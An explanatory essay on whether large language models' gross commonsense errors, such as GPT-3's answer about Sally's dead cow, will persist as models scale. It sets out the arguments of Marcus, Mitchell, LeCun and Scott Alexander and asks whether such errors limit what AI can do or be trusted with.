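# Will AI keep making gross errors, and does that limit how far it can go?

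## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Large language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text, then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Their abilities are uneven in a way that human abilities seldom are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls these abilities "jagged" because the same systems do very well on difficult benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and fail at some basic tasks. Some of those failures are gross errors, which are errors on matters that an ordinary competent person would almost never get wrong.

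Researchers disagree about what gross errors mean. Some think the errors show that AI systems do not understand what they are doing, and that the systems will therefore keep making them however much they improve, which limits how far AI can go. Others expect each new generation of systems to remove them. Still others treat reliability (how consistently a system succeeds, and how bad its failures are) as an engineering problem, separate from both ability and understanding.

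### How a language model is made

A neural network consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The strengths of the connections, called weights or parameters, determine the network's output. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he ____. "Deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then works out how each weight contributed to the network's error and adjusts it to raise the true word's probability. If the network gave the true word a probability *p*, the program changes the weights to reduce −log *p*, a penalty that is zero when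 *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* nears zero. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples.

The training procedure doesn't check sentences against the world. A model learns about cows because doing so helps it predict text about cows. People disagree about what has to form inside the network for it to predict text well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network trained this way learns a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world behaves. Sceptics think much shallower regularities in the text are enough.

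For years developers improved models mainly by scaling, which originally meant using more parameters, data and computation in pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had about 175 billion. In post-training, which follows pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from model size alone.

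That extra computation goes largely into reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The same report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and explained that white sugar looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle, found that neither fitted well, and settled on a coffee bean. Developers also connect models to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A model that uses such tools to take a series of actions toward a goal is called an agent.

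These additions complicate any argument about limits. An objection to training ever larger networks on ever more text may also apply to a model that has been trained on millions of checkable problems and can use a calculator for arithmetic, but anyone making the objection has to show that it does.

### From the "barrier of meaning" to four steps

The idea that a lack of understanding holds AI back is older than language models. In 1986 the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota wondered whether AI would ever break through what he called the "barrier of meaning". Mitchell (2019) took up the phrase in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, an essay first published in the New York Times in November 2018, and argued that programs that do not understand their inputs in any humanlike way will fail unexpectedly. One of her examples was Google Translate, which translated "pen" as a writing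 instrument in a sentence about a pig in a pen.

Two years later, Mitchell was more guarded, writing in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020) that the lack of understanding "may underlie" the limits on reliability. She reported that participants in a workshop on the subject shared this intuition but had no agreed definition of "understanding". Here the word means a grasp of how things work that lets one handle cases unlike those seen before, though what counts as having it is still disputed.

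Spelled out, the claim runs as follows:

1. AI systems lack understanding.
2. Because they lack it, they make gross errors.
3. Each generation makes fewer of these errors, but the kind of error stays.
4. This limits what AI can become, or what people can trust it with.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. A system with no understanding would still not make gross errors if its training had included something close to every question anyone will ever ask it. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander supposes that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would dismiss such a system as a giant lookup table, which it might be. It is also unsafe to infer a lack of understanding from an error. Alexander gave a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had used on GPT-3, and the child got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He tested only one child, but few people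 would say that a five-year-old who misses a quarter of such questions has no grasp of the world.

Even if missing understanding causes today's gross errors, later training might supply it, and the errors would disappear. Alexander imagines a benchmark containing every reasoning problem one might give a human, on which GPT-2 scores 20% and GPT-3 40%, and sees no reason why a later model could not reach 100%. Gary Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), agrees that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", but finds "zero qualitative change" between the two models.

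The two men are talking about different quantities. If one system fails on a tenth of the questions of some kind and its successor fails on a thousandth, the error rate has fallen a hundredfold, but the same kind of error still occurs. If a billion people each asked the successor one such question, it would give a million wrong answers. One would expect the error rate to fall whether this kind of error is disappearing or only becoming rarer.

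In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that an AI system could keep making this kind of error and still have general intelligence. They expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks. But they take general intelligence to be the ability to reach many sorts of goals in many sorts of settings, and a few bizarre failures do not show that a system lacks it, just as falling for optical illusions does not show that humans lack it.

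How capable AI can become is also a separate question from what people can trust it with. A system that often makes gross errors can still do first-rate work if its output is easy to check and someone discards the errors. A much lower error rate may be intolerable if nobody checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques cannot bring failure rates down to the level that many high-stakes settings require. That is evidence about what people can trust AI with, but it doesn't settle how hard a problem AI will eventually be able to solve.

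### Sally's cow, and three meanings of "resolved"

In the spring of 2022, users of GPT-3 discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised the model's scores on some benchmarks. Marcus was suspicious and asked Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and his frequent co-author, to test it. The method failed on the first question Davis tried. He typed "Sally's cow died yesterday. When will the cow be alive again?" and added the phrase. GPT-3's output stated that someone must first bury the cow, which takes a few hours, and that the birth of a new cow would then take another nine months. Its final answer was that nine months was "the earliest the cow will be alive again".

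Much of this answer is sensible, since cows do carry their calves for about nine months and the steps come in a reasonable order. But the question falsely presupposes that the cow will live again, and GPT-3's answer substituted a different cow instead of correcting this. Davis posted variants in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. When he replaced "the cow" with "Sally's cow", the answer was that a cow needs food, water and air, and that someone would have to give her these. Other answers in the series were correct or acceptable, so even in 2022 GPT-3 made this error on only some attempts.

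In the least demanding sense, the error is resolved if a current model passes the published example. A tester gives the model Davis's exact words several times, and it must reply each time that the cow will stay dead. This test is easy to run but shows little, because the question has been on the web since 2022 and may well be in the training data. Memorised answers can greatly inflate a score. Mitchell notes in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

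Retesting only old failures also misses backsliding, where a model loses answers that it used to get right. Davis raised this objection after Alexander took six questions that the original GPT-3 had got wrong and found that a newer version got four of them right. That result could also be partly luck. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) counted 71 successes in the original 157 tests, or 45%, along with 70 failures and 16 flawed responses. If every answer were an independent draw at that rate, a model that had not improved at all would pass four or more of the six about one time in four. GPT-3 was surely less random than that, but six questions are still weak evidence of improvement.

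A more demanding meaning is that fresh examples of the same kind pass. For the cow, a tester would write new questions, after the model's training ended, that turn on the same piece of knowledge: a living thing is alive until it dies and not afterwards. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) contains a good one. Mable has a heart rate of 75 at 9 AM and a normal blood pressure at 7 PM, and she dies at 11 PM. Was she alive at noon? GPT-4 replied that it was impossible to say definitively. So the model that followed GPT-3 still stumbled over life and death, although it now erred towards caution where GPT-3 had raised the dead. (This is history. It tells us nothing about the models of 2026.)

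Whether a kind of error persists depends on how broadly it is defined. The kind could be errors on questions about dead animals, on questions with a false presupposition, or on everything Marcus calls "biological reasoning", one of six headings under which he and Davis sorted GPT-3's failures. A fair test has to set the definition beforehand, because a critic who defines the kind broadly will nearly always find another instance, and a developer who defines it narrowly can soon declare it gone.

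Even then, a test can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model answers 300 fresh questions without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of such questions, since a model with a 1% failure rate would answer all 300 correctly about one time in twenty. A perfect score also doesn't justify the conclusion we would draw about a person. A teacher can infer from a few well-chosen answers that a pupil has grasped a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of familiar ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sets a formal condition for applying such tests to models: a test designed for humans is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways humans do. If it doesn't, it can answer the key questions correctly and still lack the concept.

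"Resolved" can also mean that a model's error rate is below that of a competent person. To test this, people and models must answer the same questions under the same conditions, and the tester has to decide which people to use. Alexander's five-year-old is a human baseline but not a competent adult. For Sally's cow the standard would be very high, because hardly any adult who is paying attention would get it wrong. It would be lower over a long and tedious set of questions, because people's attention lapses. A model could therefore beat people on average and still, once in a thousand questions, make a mistake that no attentive person would make. Whether that counts as resolved depends on whether one cares about the number of mistakes or takes such a mistake as a sign of missing understanding.

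### A definition people can bet on

Alexander has also opened a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. It is titled *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to …* and is about egregious errors by large language models. Traders have put the chance of a yes slightly below 50%. The answer is yes if Marcus, or someone in his role, finds three "extremely obvious questions" that an average teenager would be sure to get right and that a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. "Bizarre hacking-like tricks" do not count, and Alexander's example of one is a rare string of characters that some models could not process because of how they split text into pieces.

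This definition of a gross error has real merits. It uses a human standard, requires the failure to be repeatable, and excludes quirks that have little to do with reasoning. It makes Marcus's task easier by letting him search any subject for as long as he likes and requiring only three examples. But the repeatability requirement is strict. A question that the chatbot gets wrong 40% of the time doesn't count, although most people would be alarmed by a colleague who told them that often that a dead cow would recover.

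The traders' comments reveal further gaps. One trader asked whether it counts as a trick to use very specific wording that a human would follow and a chatbot would not. Others discussed tools. A chatbot that can run code can count the letters in a word correctly, but it may not run the code unless the user tells it to. Commenters also argued about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. With eight discs it takes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. One commenter did it without a mistake, and a teenager could too, but it is unclear how many teenagers would sit through it.

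The terms exclude some important failures. One is fabrication, where a system produces a false statement and presents it as fact. A chatbot's summary of a book that does not exist would not count, because the average teenager could not have given a correct summary either, even though the teenager would not have made one up. The terms also intentionally exclude deliberate attacks, though anyone who deploys a system in public has to worry about them.

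The largest omission from Alexander's terms is action. They cover questions and answers, but an agent's gross error may be deleting a file or making a purchase nobody wanted, perhaps before a human can step in. Small error rates also matter more for agents, because errors compound over many steps. An agent that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each of 100 steps, and cannot recover from a mistake, will finish its task cleanly only about 37% of the time. Yet a 1% failure rate is far below the 50% Marcus would need to win.

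## The case that the limit is fundamental

Melanie Mitchell, Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Yann LeCun all think that gross errors come from the way language models learn, and that larger models trained the same way will therefore keep making them. They have not always agreed. Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025) that when he claimed deep learning (many-layered neural networks) was hitting a wall, LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. LeCun now makes a similar claim about language models, though he and Marcus disagree about how to fix the problem.

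### Right answers for the wrong reasons

One of the failures in Mitchell's 2018 essay on the barrier of meaning was a mistranslated "pen". By June 2026 she was writing about systems that had earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July she said of this progress that she "never would've dreamed it", in Quanta Magazine's podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). But she maintained in The Yale Review that the systems' unhumanlike failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed".

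She objects less to the number of errors than to where they fall. In people, one skill usually predicts similar skills. To show that this fails for AI, she cites a study in which models did substantially worse on simple word problems after researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. Their size makes no difference, so Oliver has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Subtracting the five small ones gives 185, the answer one would expect from a system that has learned that a number after "but" should usually be subtracted.

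Mitchell worries that a system can reach right answers for the wrong reasons. Her clearest example comes from a 2018 paper on a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. Rulers often appeared in the photographs of malignant lesions but not in those of benign ones, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, and a ruler is much easier to detect than a melanoma. The network therefore became more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and the people training it did not notice at first.

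A better test score would not have exposed this if the test photographs came from the same sort of clinic, because the rulers helped there too. The network would misjudge a harmless mole photographed beside a ruler, and the mistake would make no sense to a doctor, who knows that rulers don't cause cancer. Cropping out the rulers would fix it, but the same training procedure could still produce other shortcuts. This is probably the best reason for thinking that a kind of error can persist after every known example has been fixed.

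The skin-lesion network was an image classifier, so it shows what can happen in a neural network but doesn't establish that the same thing happens in chatbots. Mitchell also describes a case closer to today's systems, in which an AI system did well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When experimenters removed the diagrams, the system could still answer the questions, because something in the wording correlated with the correct answers.

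### Fixed examples and an unfixed problem

Marcus and Davis published their case against GPT-3 in Technology Review in August 2020. They sorted the model's failures under six headings:

- biological reasoning
- physical reasoning
- social reasoning
- practical reasoning
- object and individual tracking, which means keeping account of who and what is where
- non sequiturs

By 2022 a newer version of GPT-3 could handle some of their examples. It could tell that clothes left at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected were still there. It did less well with a story about a defence lawyer who discovers on the morning of a court appearance that their suit trousers are badly stained. The lawyer also owns a clean and very stylish bathing suit. The model's continuation had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court and gave advice on how to apologise for it.

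Marcus held that both versions had the same underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". A person who has such a model of a courtroom can work out that a judge will object to a bathing suit, however expensive it is, without having read about a similar case. Language models, on his account, have only ever larger sets of data about how people use sequences of words. More data makes a model right more often, because more questions resemble something in the data, but it gives the model no other way to work out an answer when a question resembles nothing there.

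Arithmetic shows the difference most clearly. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a language model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 50 million records of worked arithmetic, that still got many long multiplications wrong. Marcus remarked that a 70% success rate would be great for free throws in basketball, but 47,323 × 19,223 is always 909,690,029, and a close answer is still wrong. A child who has learned long multiplication has a short rule that works for numbers of any length. The child will sometimes make mistakes, but doesn't need 50 million examples to learn the rule. Marcus took the model's failures as evidence that it had never learned it.

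### The long tail

Rare cases matter so much to this argument because there are so many of them. LeCun describes the problem in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. After pre-training, developers pay experts to write good answers to many questions and train the model on those answers. This can cover the common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite, so there is always a "long tail" that nobody prepared the model for. When a user asks one of these, LeCun says, a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid".

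A rough calculation shows how slowly such a tail can shrink. Suppose there are a billion kinds of question, and that the second most common kind comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. (Word frequencies in a language roughly follow this pattern.) A developer who covers the thousand most common kinds has covered about 35% of what users ask. Covering a million kinds brings this to about 68%, and covering a hundred million brings it to about 89%, which still leaves about one question in nine of an unfamiliar kind. Each tenfold increase in the number of kinds covered adds only about 11 percentage points.

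The calculation's result depends on the assumption that a model has to learn every kind of question separately. If learning a thousand kinds taught a model how to handle a million more, the tail would shrink quickly. This is called generalizing, and people are good at it. LeCun gives the example of a teenager, who learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder and one of the people most responsible for today's language models, said in the autumn of 2025 that the models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and he called this "a very fundamental thing". Mitchell quotes the remark in The Yale Review. It counts for more than a sceptic's would, because Sutskever had argued two years earlier that a network trained to predict text learns a world model. He evidently thinks a system can have some kind of world model and still generalize badly.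 If Sutskever is right on both points, Marcus's diagnosis is too simple, but Marcus could still be right that the errors will continue.

However, learning worse than people do doesn't set a ceiling, because a poor learner can still become very good with enough practice. The long-tail argument is a reason to expect errors to decline slowly and turn up in odd places, but we can't use it to predict how rare they will eventually become.

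### Whether text is enough

LeCun has a further argument, about what a model learns from rather than how well it learns. In a 2022 essay in the magazine Noema, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", even if it were trained until the heat death of the universe. Text leaves out much about the world, partly because people write for readers who already know it. Hardly anyone writes down, for example, that a cup stays where it is when you leave the room.

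LeCun said in Paris in July 2026 that the public text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, and that about as much data reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years of life, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. For a child who is awake twelve hours a day, that is about 1.6 million bytes a second. So a four-year-old has had about as much training data as the biggest language models, and all of it came directly from the world.

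Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, whereas a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation into a few million bytes. Children who are born blind also grow up to understand the world well with none of this visual data. They do have a body, other senses and the ability to try things out, which suggests that Mitchell's emphasis on acting in the world is better supported than LeCun's byte count.

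LeCun also argues that the method behind language models does not carry over to the physical world. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so it can assign a probability to every possible next word. Nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Researchers have tried cutting the pictures into small squares and predicting those one by one, as if they were words. In LeCun's view this doesn't work well, because so many of the details depend on things that are not in the earlier frames, and a model that has to predict every detail uses its capacity on the unpredictable ones.

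That argument is about cameras and sensors, and it explains clumsy robots better than it explains errors on the kiwi problem or Sally's cow, where the text contains everything a system needs. For errors in text, the case has to rely on poor generalization and missing knowledge of the world.

### What is missing, and from which systems

Mitchell thinks language models lack most of what shapes how humans learn. People are curious, constantly intervene in the world, have bodies and care about the consequences of what they do. She writes in The Yale Review that a language model has no body and no motivations of its own. She concludes that any world models such systems may have "are not like ours". Her claim is more cautious than Marcus's because it allows that the systems may have world models.

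Marcus and Davis think the missing part is symbols and rules, as in older AI programs that stored facts explicitly and reasoned over them with logic. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with such systems in hybrids he calls neurosymbolic. His example in 2022 was Jurassic-X, a language model with symbolic components from the company AI21. It could handle some questions about time where a language model alone would give more weight to old data than new.

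LeCun wants neural networks to learn the missing part instead. In *Learning Abstractions* he defines a world model as something that takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow. A system with such a model can plan, even in a new situation, by predicting the results of different sequences of actions and picking the sequence that best meets its goal. To get around the problem of unpredictable detail, he proposes an architecture called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). One part of the network turns its input into an abstract description that leaves out such detail, and another part makes predictions about that description. He compares this to astronomers beginning to treat the Earth as one more planet going round the Sun, which made the apparent backward motion of some planets easy to predict.

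There is some evidence for this approach. French Tech Journal reports that models from AMI Labs, LeCun's company, can flag physically impossible events in a video. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That supports LeCun's view that size is not all that matters. It is a separate question whether a better picture of the world leads to fewer gross errors in answers or actions. LeCun also has a financial stake in the question, since AMI Labs raised a reported $1 billion to build world models, as Dina (2026) noted in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

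None of them believes that AI as such has reached its limit. LeCun told Manyika that there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. But he rules out getting there "by just scaling up LLMs", as he put it in a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Marcus thinks AI could someday be a trillion-dollar annual market, but expects this to require a different and more reliable kind of AI. Mitchell attributes the inconsistency of today's systems to "intrinsic limitations" of language models, but hopes that studying their inner workings will reveal which mistakes they are likely to make and "maybe how to fix them". Sutskever runs a company called Safe Superintelligence, so he presumably doesn't consider poor generalization unfixable either.

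The argument therefore depends on what counts as a language model. LeCun concedes that some systems now generate many candidate lines of reasoning and use a second network to pick the best, but he calls these "no longer pure LLMs". Marcus exempts anything with a symbolic component. The leading systems of 2026 search, run code and check their work with other programs. The claim that pure language models cannot get past a certain point may well be true and still apply to hardly anything that companies now sell. To apply to current systems, it has to mean that adding search, code and checking leaves the old weakness in place.

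### After the mathematics of 2026

A result in mathematics tests that claim. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The original hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, and it is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported the result in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, using the title to mock "stochastic parrots", a dismissive term for language models from 2021.

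Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons not to generalize from it. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work over months. He and Claude relied on the proof assistant Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that at least hundreds of people had built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus likened the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which amazed people but led to little else.

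Mitchell had raised the same comparison in July, as a question, when she and Steven Strogatz discussed on the Quanta Magazine podcast whether pure mathematics might "expire" for humans. Strogatz had brought up an AI solution to Paul Erdős's unit distance problem. Mitchell was willing to call the solution creative, because it joined two parts of mathematics that nobody had thought to combine in this way. But it also reminded her of EURISKO, a decades-old program that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a human had to pick out the interesting ones. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new system had gone down and how it had recognised the right one. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, similarly complained in October that OpenAI had not disclosed the failure rate behind a large batch of results. He wrote that the system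 might be a step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean with no generality at all.

The failure rate does matter. If Lean throws out the bad proofs, a system can make any number of gross errors on the way to a correct theorem. But Lean can only reject wrong steps, so something else has to come up with the right ones, and lucky guessing could not produce 17.4 million lines of them. The Deep Blue comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use Claude for almost everything they do with text.

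LeCun responded that mathematics is the wrong place to look. In Seoul on 12 October, he observed that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams while robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mitchell cited an old saying in AI, that easy things are hard and hard things are easy. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), another report of the Seoul event, LeCun explained that predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world. "Predictable" seems to refer to his technical argument, that a proof consists of symbols from a short list and a video doesn't, because a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859 was not predictable in the ordinary sense.

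All three therefore have a plausible explanation of why success in mathematics leaves their view intact, but these explanations may be hard to test. In 2021 Mitchell described a program that played an Atari game very well but had to relearn it after someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. When asked in 2026 whether machines still couldn't transfer their skill, she said she didn't know how to talk about transfer when a model has been "trained on everything", especially in mathematics. That is a reasonable answer, but if nobody can say which problems lie outside the training data, nobody can confirm that those are the ones that cause the errors.

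Marcus's position has shifted in a different way. Nine days before his post on the Riemann Hypothesis, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the AI industry's finances were breaking down. He wrote that he had also warned that language models were unreliable, and that a raft of studies showing poor returns on investment "seems to bear that out". Poor returns are weak evidence of unreliability, since a company can lose money on a reliable product that costs too much to run. Marcus also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. In 2022 he had seen no qualitative change in reliability at all. He now grants that there is an argument that it is improving, but replies that it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. That is a much weaker claim than saying that no amount of scaling can remove the errors.

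### From "still fails" to "does not understand"

Mitchell herself offers the best way to judge whether a failure shows a lack of understanding. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A student who freezes in an exam can fail questions they know how to answer, and one who has memorised the textbook solution can answer correctly but be unable to solve a slightly different problem. So a right or wrong answer alone is weak evidence of whether someone understands.

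Changing the question in a controlled way does give useful evidence. Mitchell tells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner, and also when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst could conclude that Hans was reading faces, because a horse reading faces would fail under exactly those conditions and a horse doing arithmetic would not. If Pfungst had known only that Hans got a third of his sums wrong, he could have concluded very little.

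By this standard, the sceptics' evidence is uneven. The ruler and the missing diagrams are good evidence because in both cases we know what the system relied on instead. The kiwi problem is fairly good evidence, though we would want to know how many schoolchildren also subtract the five. A collection of odd answers, such as the lawyer's bathing suit, is suggestive at most. Marcus acknowledged this in 2022. He and Davis had only borrowed access to GPT-3, enough for about 150 examples, and he said that such testing gives "a pretty good hunch" but could not firmly establish any particular example.

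"Does not understand" may also be the wrong conclusion. Mitchell mentions a philosopher who distinguished 25 types of understanding, and she doubts that any single type is the real one. She has found that a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then often fail, in weird ways, to answer questions about it. She describes this as understanding along one dimension but not another. That description fits the evidence better than a flat denial, but it weakens the argument somewhat, because a system that lacks understanding in some respects may acquire it later.

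Critics suspect that the sceptics would never admit it if that happened. Scott Alexander described a cycle in which someone shows that an AI fails at a trivial task and says that the task requires true intelligence. A bigger model of the same sort then does the task, and the objectors find a slightly less trivial one. Marcus replied that "the overall goalposts have remained the same". They were all in *Rebooting AI*, which he and Davis published in 2019 and which went to press before they had heard of GPT-2. In his view, the argument holds as long as the general phenomenon recurs, even if particular examples stop working.

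This is a largely fair account of his own record. He was asking for reliable reasoning about time, space and cause roughly three years before ChatGPT came out. He also offered a test, saying that with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. But he didn't say how many questions they could ask, or what share of the answers had to be wrong. Two determined people who could choose their own questions could probably find lots of failures in a system that fails once in a hundred tries, and they might do the same with a tired person.

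## The case that progress removes the failures

Scott Alexander declined Marcus's bet because he too expected Marcus and Davis to find plenty of failures in GPT-4. But in two posts in June 2022, he argued that one model's mistakes are a poor guide to what its successors will be unable to do. He was mostly extrapolating from a short record of improvement, but Ilya Sutskever and researchers who study scaling have given reasons why the trend might continue.

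### Failures and fixes

Alexander wrote the first post, *My Bet*, after trying to get stained glass designs from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. DALL-E made silly mistakes, and he guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of them. A reader called Vitor replied that the lack of "an actual internal world model" was "the very heart of the issue". The two made a bet, which Alexander won in 2025. Marcus conceded this in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* but did not accept that AI had mastered the general skill.

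Alexander was confident because he had seen the same thing happen with GPT-2. In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. In its completions, two trophies on a table plus one more made five, and a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. By June 2022 a newer version of GPT-3 completed five to seven of nine such prompts correctly, depending on how strictly one marks them. Marcus and Davis had long since moved on to less trivial prompts, such as the one about the lawyer with the bathing suit.

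Some of the remaining failures were arguably not failures. GPT-3, like GPT-2, continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus had marked this wrong, since someone from Trenton, New Jersey, most likely speaks English. But Americans don't tell one another in English that they are fluent in English, so a speaker who mentions fluency probably means another language. When Alexander gave the model "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", it answered "English". The model had the relevant knowledge, but the original prompt didn't require it.

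Alexander stressed that none of this proved Marcus wrong. He compared GPT with ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. If a user typed "Hello" an hour into a conversation, ELIZA would say hello back and try to start a new one. A programmer could fix that, and then the next complaint, and ELIZA would still have nothing like human intelligence. So a run of fixes doesn't show that a system understands, but it does make particular failures weaker evidence of a permanent gap. If a later model of the same type answers a question correctly, then answering it didn't require anything such models permanently lack.

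### Understanding as a matter of degree

Marcus treats the ability to model the world as something a system either has or lacks. In his second post, Alexander suggested that people have world models only in a loose sense, as a mess of thought patterns that on a good day come close to what the term describes. On this view, shallow pattern-matching gets deeper as more brainpower becomes available, and modelling the world is among the deepest kinds.

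Alexander's evidence is that people make GPT-like mistakes when they are young, asleep or not paying attention. His five-year-old test subject made some. Shortly before his wedding, Alexander dreamed that his bride failed to appear and he married a friend so as not to disappoint the guests, which made total sense to him at the time. He also made an attention mistake while writing *My Bet*. GPT-3 had garbled a story about buying a boy a top, and Alexander called this "the top prompt", but each time he reread his own sentence, he thought he had meant the first prompt in the article. If the same brain can give good answers when it works well and silly ones when it doesn't, silly answers from a language model could mean that it has too little of something rather than none.

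Alexander also cited the psychologist Alexander Luria, who asked Uzbek peasants in the Soviet Union logic questions. Luria told one man that there were no camels in Germany and that a certain city was in Germany, then asked whether the city had camels. The man replied that if it was a large city, it should have some. Alexander took such answers as a sign that people have to learn formal logic by building on weaker abilities. That may be right, but the example is a poor match for GPT-3's errors. The peasants knew a lot about camels, and another of them explained that he did not talk about what he had not seen, a sensible caution that language models need more of.

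The comparison with the brain extends beyond shared mistakes. When one area of the brain dies, another can often take over its work. Most readers also use about the same area for reading, although writing is too recent for evolution to have built an area for it. Alexander inferred that much of the brain starts out as fairly uniform material that experience shapes, much as training shapes a neural network. He also doubted that the roughly five million years since humans and chimpanzees split were long enough to evolve a fundamentally new design, though they were long enough to evolve a bigger brain. He gave what he called the "irresponsible answer" that the human brain has 100 trillion parameters. By that estimate, GPT-2 was about 100,000 times too small and GPT-3 about 1,000 times too small. He thought it odd to declare the approach a failure when GPT-3 already reasoned noticeably better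 than GPT-2.

Neuroscience provides some support for this. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly trying to predict what its senses will deliver next. If so, it too acquires its model of the world through prediction. Alexander discusses the theory in a later post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*.

However, people learn from far less data than language models do. This is more probably because evolution gave us a better way of learning than because it did our pre-training for us, which is a common explanation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution can't have handed down a trained network of that size. If it gave us a better way of learning instead, a language model could resemble the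 brain in learning by prediction and still need vastly more examples to reach the same depth.

Alexander was close to 50% confident in the pattern-matching theory. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, and he suggested beating a ten-year-old child as a possible standard. His forecast would still hold if the model made a few such errors.

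### What it takes to predict the next word

In 2023, Patel asked Sutskever whether predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) could ever take AI beyond human performance. Sutskever answered that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. His argument explains why a program trained only to predict text might come to understand anything.

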